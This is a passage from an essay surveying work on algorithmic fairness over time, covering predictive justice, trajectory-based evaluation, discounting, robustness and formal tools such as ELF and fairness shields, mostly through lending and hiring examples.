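The algorithm treats all four the same way, which is consistent if only credit risk matters. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that injustice has made the four cases different. They therefore require human decision-makers to consider how social structures have shaped each case, to question the algorithm's output, and to suspend belief and gather more information when the evidence is too uncertain.

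Elster mostly protects decisions by limiting what people know, whereas Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want decision-makers to know more and use their judgement. They also accept that the fairness of an algorithmic procedure often depends on whether its outcomes meet an independent standard of justice. They therefore seem to be natural allies of Fazelpour and colleagues, since both start from the premise that society is unjust and deny that fairness can be inferred from a model's statistics alone.

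But recognising that the single mother's case is different does not settle how to treat her. If the company lends to her and she defaults, she could end up worse off, as borrowers did in the lending model discussed earlier. A smaller loan might serve her better. People deliberating about her case still have to estimate the consequences, and the knowledge they need is scarce, which is also why long-run targets are unreliable.

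### Standards for the model itself

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, the philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) separate the justice of a prediction from the justice of what people do with it. In their view, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They disagree both with those who would judge models on performance alone and leave all social costs to policymakers, and with those who tell engineers to forget abstract criteria and build just societies.

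Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of a disadvantaged group and 20% of an advantaged one. If better data would change these figures to 22% and 21%, the original model probably violates Lazar and Stone's principle. A model that was wrong about 30% of both groups would satisfy a parity metric but help nobody. Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't count that as an improvement, though it doesn't specify how large a decline in accuracy for the advantaged group would be disproportionate.

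Lazar and Stone accept some inequality. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will generally perform better for some than for others, because the groups' data differ. Lazar and Stone object to poor performance that someone could have avoided. They mention exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are built with lighter skin as the norm. They consider the injustice greater when the cause is more objectionable or the organisation endorsing the model is more powerful.

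Lazar and Stone argue for keeping this standard separate from judgements about decisions. People often justify a decision by citing a prediction, which is circular if they chose the prediction to suit the decision. Engineers could also start building models to support political ends, which could bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone therefore want engineers to test a model across a range of reasonable cutoffs and let people with proper authority choose the cutoff.

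Predictive justice does not capture everything that matters about a model. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing algorithms that both follow crime patterns and harm some groups more than others. It argues that neither predictive justice nor its rivals can fully explain why the two algorithms seem morally different.

Fazelpour and colleagues could accept most of Lazar and Stone's position. Both groups start from existing injustice, and Lazar and Stone agree that outcomes and procedures matter more than predictions. They probably disagree about where an engineer's responsibility ends. Using a model can change the population, so an engineer who tests it only on existing data may not know whether it will keep meeting even Lazar and Stone's standard. Lazar and Stone's worry about democracy is still a serious one for Fazelpour and colleagues, because anyone who weighs the long-term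 effects of a lending model is making political choices. That worry is a reason to consider who should judge those effects, not to ignore them.

### Is fairness a property of algorithms at all?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the experience as disillusioning. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that people can learn little about justice from an algorithm's statistics and should assess the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", which includes the organisation, its staff, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them.

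His best evidence is Megan Stevenson's study of risk scores for bail in Kentucky. White defendants benefited more than black defendants after courts introduced the scores, but the scores were not more biased than the judges had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scores alone could not have found the cause, because it lay in how judges in different counties responded to them.

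Narayanan also argues that concern with disparities distracts from other harms. Hiring-software companies advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its tools predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when investigators added a bookshelf to the background. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants at random, so meeting that standard is weak evidence that a tool treats people well.

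When a disparity reflects past injustice, Narayanan thinks scholars cannot settle how much of it a company must correct. In 2016, for example, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how large a gap is acceptable, a view close to Lazar and Stone's.

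But calling algorithmic fairness a category error goes too far. Narayanan himself lists cases in which people found a discriminatory algorithm and acted, including a gender-biased résumé screener that Amazon abandoned. Those algorithms were faulty in much the way Lazar and Stone describe. His examples do show that nobody can tell from a model's statistics alone whether the resulting decisions are just.

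Fazelpour and colleagues would agree with that, and like Narayanan they accept metrics as a way of detecting problems. But Narayanan is more willing to calculate outcomes, whereas they share much of Elster's doubt about justifying policies by predicted results. Narayanan praises a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Narayanan warns that such calculations can conceal value judgements, but he wants more of them.

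Narayanan's definition of the system includes wider society, but most of his proposed reforms concern how one organisation sets goals, weighs costs and handles appeals. In the simulated job market described earlier, workplaces became segregated because applicants moved between employers. Reforming any one employer's bureaucracy would not have stopped that movement.

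## Judging the whole course of events

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks propose judging trajectories, or whole courses of events, as well as outcomes and procedures. In lending, a trajectory might begin when a lender adopts a rule. Some borrowers then default, others stop applying, rival lenders respond, and the lender revises its rule.

Fazelpour and colleagues hold that the moral value of a trajectory depends partly on features of the trajectory as a whole, and is neither the sum of the values of its moments nor the value of the procedure that produced it. In a footnote, they describe trajectories as an additional object of appraisal, so a lender must still ask whether its borrowers end up better off and whether its staff take bribes. They discuss a trajectory's timing, its robustness, and how people represent it.

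### Injustice on the way to a goal

A target state defines where reformers should end up, but not whom they may wrong in the meantime. Fazelpour and colleagues object to the assumption that such wrongs are acceptable because they are temporary. They also doubt that there is usually a final state to reach, since a society keeps changing after an intervention meets its target. Speed matters too, because one plan might achieve a decent result quickly while another achieves a better one slowly.

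Suppose policy A wrongs 20 people every year, while policy B wrongs 60 people a year for three years and 5 a year after that.

| Total number of people wronged after | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60 | 180 |
| 11 years | 220 | 220 |
| 20 years | 400 | 265 |

Policy A looks better over ten years and policy B over twelve. One way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to count every future year but give later years less weight. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the value of an action in this form:

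Σ γᵗ E[v(sₜ₊₁)]

Here v(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the state of the world after step t, E is the expected value given the action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, all times count equally. If it is 0, only the immediate consequences count, which is how Card and Smith interpret the usual outcome-based fairness metrics. In the invented example, policy B is better over an unlimited future only if γ is at least about 0.9, meaning that each year's wrongs count at least 90% as much as the previous year's.

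A discount factor can't settle who should bear the harm, because the extra people policy B wrongs in its first three years are mostly different from those it spares later. Fazelpour and colleagues say that comparing such policies requires a view of what present and future people are each entitled to, but they offer no general rule for doing so.

Two trajectories can also reach the same end state and still seem unequally fair. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) imagine sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country throughout. Each country gets 40,000 doses either way, but the second plan seems fairer because early doses prevent illness.

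Checking the gap every month would reveal this difference, but not every difference that matters. Suppose one country is 10,000 doses ahead at each monthly check. In one history country A is always ahead, and in another the two countries take turns. A score based only on the size of each month's gap would rate the histories equally, although country B is behind throughout the first. Alamdari and colleagues point out more generally that a single number for each moment can fail to show who was treated unfairly. This supports the claim about summing more strongly than anything in the original paper does.

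### Acting now or learning first

Fazelpour and colleagues' original argument against summing is that people can revise an intervention as they learn, so it may be worth accepting some harm now to do better later. They compare this with clinical trials, which researchers run even though some participants may be harmed or miss out on a beneficial treatment, because the results help later patients. They also cite John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", the idea that people find better ways to live by trying different ones. They conclude that the value of a trajectory must include the value of what people learn from it, and that no single period is the right one for adding up benefits and harms.

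A consequentialist, who judges actions by their consequences, can reply that the benefits of learning already appear in later moments. Suppose a lender must choose between two rules, A and B. One will wrong 10 people a year and the other 40, and the lender is 80% confident that A is the better rule. If it uses A for ten years, it can expect to wrong 16 people a year, or 160 in total. If it instead applies each rule to half its applicants for a year and then keeps the better one, it wrongs 25 people in the first year and 10 in each of the next nine, or 115 in total. The trial does more harm in the first year but less overall. Adding up the harm across all ten years already includes this benefit, so adding a separate value for knowledge would count it twice.

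Summing also remains possible when people can change course, because one can evaluate a plan that specifies what to do after each possible finding. Card and Smith similarly evaluate policies that assign actions to states of the world. They also note that consequentialism does not require dividing the future into moments. A consequentialist could therefore accept the vaccine example and rank whole histories instead.

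This objection defeats the argument from learning, but a consequentialist who ranks whole histories is already judging trajectories. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a state. If the description of the final state includes country B's two-month wait, judging that state may be enough. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for some measures of how well each party is doing, a description of the present with a finite memory added can replace the full history. Other measures, such as a running total that can grow without limit, need more than a finite memory.

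*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes keeping the memory small by giving older treatment less weight. This makes fair policies easier to compute, but old wrongs gradually stop counting, which is hard to accept if the purpose is to correct historical injustice.

The paper's claim is therefore most convincing as a criticism of fairness metrics, which describe the present with almost no history. The paper does not show that trajectories have a kind of value that consequentialists cannot recognise.

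A favourable total also does not make an experiment permissible. Patients normally consent to a clinical trial, whereas loan applicants might not know they were part of an experiment. Valdrighi and colleagues mention the more troubling case of deciding bail by coin flip in order to learn from the results. Fazelpour and colleagues say trade-offs between acting well now and learning to act better are everywhere, but they do not say when people may experiment on others.

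### Reliable plans and fragile ones

An action is a robust cause of a result if it produces that result under a wide range of conditions. A hammer blow will shatter a glass even if it lands slightly off target, while a fingernail tap might shatter it only in exactly the right place. People usually prefer robust methods for practical reasons, and Fazelpour and colleagues argue that people should also prefer them for ethical reasons. A reformer may then have to choose between a plan that reliably comes close to the ideal and one that reaches it only if everything goes well.

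Suppose that two groups' hiring rates differ by 20 percentage points, and that two plans would leave the following gaps:

| | Most employers comply | Some employers comply | No employers comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable plan | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Fragile plan | 0 | 18 | 20 |

If the first two conditions were the only possible ones and their probabilities were known, the fragile plan would have the smaller expected gap when the chance that most employers comply was above 78%. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that such probabilities are rarely available outside toy examples, because calculating them takes causal knowledge that is scarce. The same scarcity makes long-run outcomes a poor target.

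But decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. The maximin rule selects the plan with the best worst case. Minimax regret selects the plan whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. If only the first two conditions are possible, both rules select the reliable plan, because its worst gap is 4 points rather than 18 and its largest shortfall is 4 points rather than 14. The preference for robustness may therefore be a familiar idea with a new name.

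Fazelpour and colleagues reply only briefly that the usual framing of choice under risk or uncertainty misses the complexity of judging robustness. The rest of their discussion suggests a better answer, that these rules work only once someone has listed the conditions to consider. If the list includes the third column, both plans have the same worst case and maximin can no longer choose between them.

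Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks think someone evaluating a hiring reform might reasonably expect partial compliance but not zero compliance. They admit that no sharp line separates reasonable possibilities from unreasonable ones, and say the distinction depends on what the evaluator ought to know and can control. Deciding which possibilities to consider therefore takes some moral judgement, which decision theory does not provide. But the need for that judgement is no reason to abandon the existing decision rules once the possibilities are settled.

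Robustness also complicates the claim that we judge trajectories. A hammer and a fingernail could break a glass in the same way, but they differ in what would have happened under other conditions. We therefore can't determine robustness from one actual sequence of events. Fazelpour and colleagues allow for this by referring to collections of trajectories. In practice they judge a strategy together with the various courses it might take, which is closer to judging a policy than their initial statement suggests.

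### When other people's wrongdoing is predictable

Fazelpour and colleagues use a hiring example to consider whether a robust plan should allow for the wrongs that other people will probably commit. In a highly racist society, two people apply for a job dealing with customers, and the much better-qualified applicant belongs to an under-represented minority. If the hiring algorithm doesn't account for the customers' racism, its predictions about how the job is likely to go will be wrong. The minority applicant, if hired, may receive worse appraisals, leave sooner and have fewer opportunities later, and the resulting records may be used to train the next version of the algorithm. If the algorithm instead ranks the other applicant higher because customers will treat that person better, the employer gives in to the racism and may become complicit in it.

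Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks leave the dilemma unresolved, and robustness alone gives the wrong kind of guidance. The weaker applicant is the safer choice because that person can succeed whether or not the customers are racist. A plan can also reliably exclude people. Robustness therefore counts in a plan's favour only if the plan's goal is worth reaching, and judging the goal means judging outcomes. Fazelpour and colleagues partly recognise this, since they value robustness in reaching or approaching desired states.

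Considering later events suggests options that a single ranking leaves out. The employer could hire the better-qualified applicant and exclude customer ratings from staff appraisals. This would protect the employee's career and keep some of the customers' prejudice out of future training data. The employer might still lose business, and someone would have to decide whether it should bear that loss. The paper does not propose this solution, but the solution fits the argument that no metric for a single decision can deal with the case.

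A reform can fail if its planners refuse to plan around other people's wrongdoing, but it may change very little if they plan around all of it. Fazelpour and colleagues note that some political philosophers worry that paying too much attention to unjust conditions makes people timid in pursuing justice, but they do not say how much weight those conditions should have.

### What a model of society includes

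Any judgement about a trajectory depends on a model of the society in which it unfolds, and someone has to decide what the model includes. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that social scientists can't build a neutral model and leave the moral evaluation to philosophers and policymakers, because which facts are relevant depends on what the decision-maker is trying to do.

An employer that wants to avoid doing further harm may need to know little about its applicants' childhoods. One that wants to compensate for unequal luck in family background and schooling needs to model those earlier causes and somehow separate luck from effort. It also needs to know what other institutions will do, since they may be trying to correct the same disadvantage. A more ambitious moral aim therefore requires more knowledge, and an employer that cannot get this knowledge may have to reconsider its aim.

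If moral judgements enter this early, a narrow group of modellers can rule out options before anyone else has considered them. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore recommend including people with different aims and experiences, for example by having affected people help design a system or propose theories about what causes a problem. Borrowers may know that a refused loan causes harms the lender never thought to record. People with different perspectives can also identify more conditions that a plan should withstand and suggest plans that nobody had considered.

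Diversity does less to settle disagreements once they are known. Borrowers, lenders and regulators may all contribute to a model and still disagree about which harms matter most. Representation also differs in kind from timing and robustness. When a model leaves out refused applicants, the fault is in how people describe the trajectory, not in the trajectory itself. Representation is therefore a good standard for judging the people who appraise trajectories, but weak evidence that trajectories have moral properties of their own.

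### Formal requirements on whole sequences

In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) try to turn concerns of this kind into an explicit method, which they call "dynamic fairness modelling". Decision-makers first state their ethical goal in ordinary language, then express it formally, and then model the later effects of each possible intervention. Other people can challenge each step separately by asking whether they share the goal, whether the formula captures it, and whether the intervention has the claimed effects.

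Schwöbel and Remmers's main example is European quotas for women on company boards, typically 30–40%. Governments usually give companies a few years to meet a quota, so it works as a long-term form of demographic parity and does not constrain each appointment. But a company could meet its quota indefinitely without any change in who is qualified for the job or what counts as a qualification. Schwöbel and Remmers argue that a good intervention should eventually become redundant. They cite the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which requires states to end such measures after achieving equality of opportunity and treatment. The formal goal becomes parity that persists without a quota, and the more basic ethical goal is to improve women's ability to compete for board seats.

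This captures much of what Fazelpour and colleagues say about timing, and it makes modelling choices easier to criticise. Two histories could both end in stable parity, but if one still needed a quota, only the other would meet the revised goal. However, Schwöbel and Remmers recommend working backwards from a goal, so they still rely on a target state, and they don't say how to weigh wrongs committed along the way. They acknowledge that the necessary model of later effects is hard to build, and they think the method suits governments better than companies, which tend to have shorter time horizons and other priorities.

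A lender may not need such a model if it has recorded what happened to earlier applicants. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm called ELF that uses records of a delayed outcome, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. ELF estimates the effects of a new model by reweighting the old outcomes. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time, the outcomes of approved applicants of that kind count 1.6 times as much.

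ELF sets aside part of the data to test the new model. The lender chooses a minimum average outcome for a group and a maximum probability, δ, of accepting a model that falls short of it. If the test doesn't provide enough confidence, ELF returns "No Solution Found". This formalizes the choice between acting and learning, although the lender's existing model may continue to do harm while the lender gathers more data.

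ELF's guarantee covers a delayed result but not what happens along the way. It also assumes that the world has not changed since the lender collected the data, which Weber and colleagues admit may be unreasonable when outcomes take years to appear. The guarantee is therefore weakest when conditions change, which is when a robust plan is supposed to keep working.

Another option is to watch for problems after deployment. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, designed a monitor that updates its estimate of the gap between two groups' average credit scores after every lending decision. They argue that models of society are too imperfect to guarantee in advance that an intervention will work. Fazelpour and colleagues similarly suggest that simple models can help people monitor an intervention as it unfolds. But the monitor needs a "change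 function" that specifies, for instance, how many points a borrower gains by repaying. If the function omits the damage a refusal does, the monitor's estimate will omit it too.

In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the closest formal counterpart to the argument about timing. They distinguish running fairness, which must hold at every step after an initial period, from limit fairness, which concerns only the value a sequence eventually approaches. In their example, two companies bid equally for advertising space, so each should receive half the adverts in the long run. Running fairness might require each company's share so far to stay between 40% and 60%.

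Suppose one of two companies receives the first 1,000 adverts and the two then alternate for ever. The sequence satisfies limit fairness, but the first company's share does not fall to 60% until 5,000 adverts have appeared. Limit fairness alone puts no bound on how long an imbalance may last.

Cano and colleagues enforce both conditions with a "shield", a program that reverses decisions more often as the sequence becomes less fair. They tested it on standard datasets with a version of demographic parity. After 500 decisions, the average gap between groups was 2.6 percentage points. The gap was 3.6 points with an earlier shield that reversed about as many decisions, and 7.2 points with another earlier shield that reversed far fewer.

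The people who set the conditions still have to make moral choices, such as how long the initial period lasts, since unfairness during that period does not count. Cano and colleagues call this choice partly a value judgement and give the example of a college that waits two years before evaluating its admissions. Their guarantees also weaken if the underlying decision probabilities change unpredictably. The shield can then keep the running average within a range in the long run, but cannot ensure that it settles at a chosen value.

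Even a perfect record on both conditions would cover only part of what Fazelpour and colleagues want people to judge. The shield tracks decisions but not their effects on people, so a lender could satisfy both conditions while defaults steadily lowered its borrowers' credit scores.
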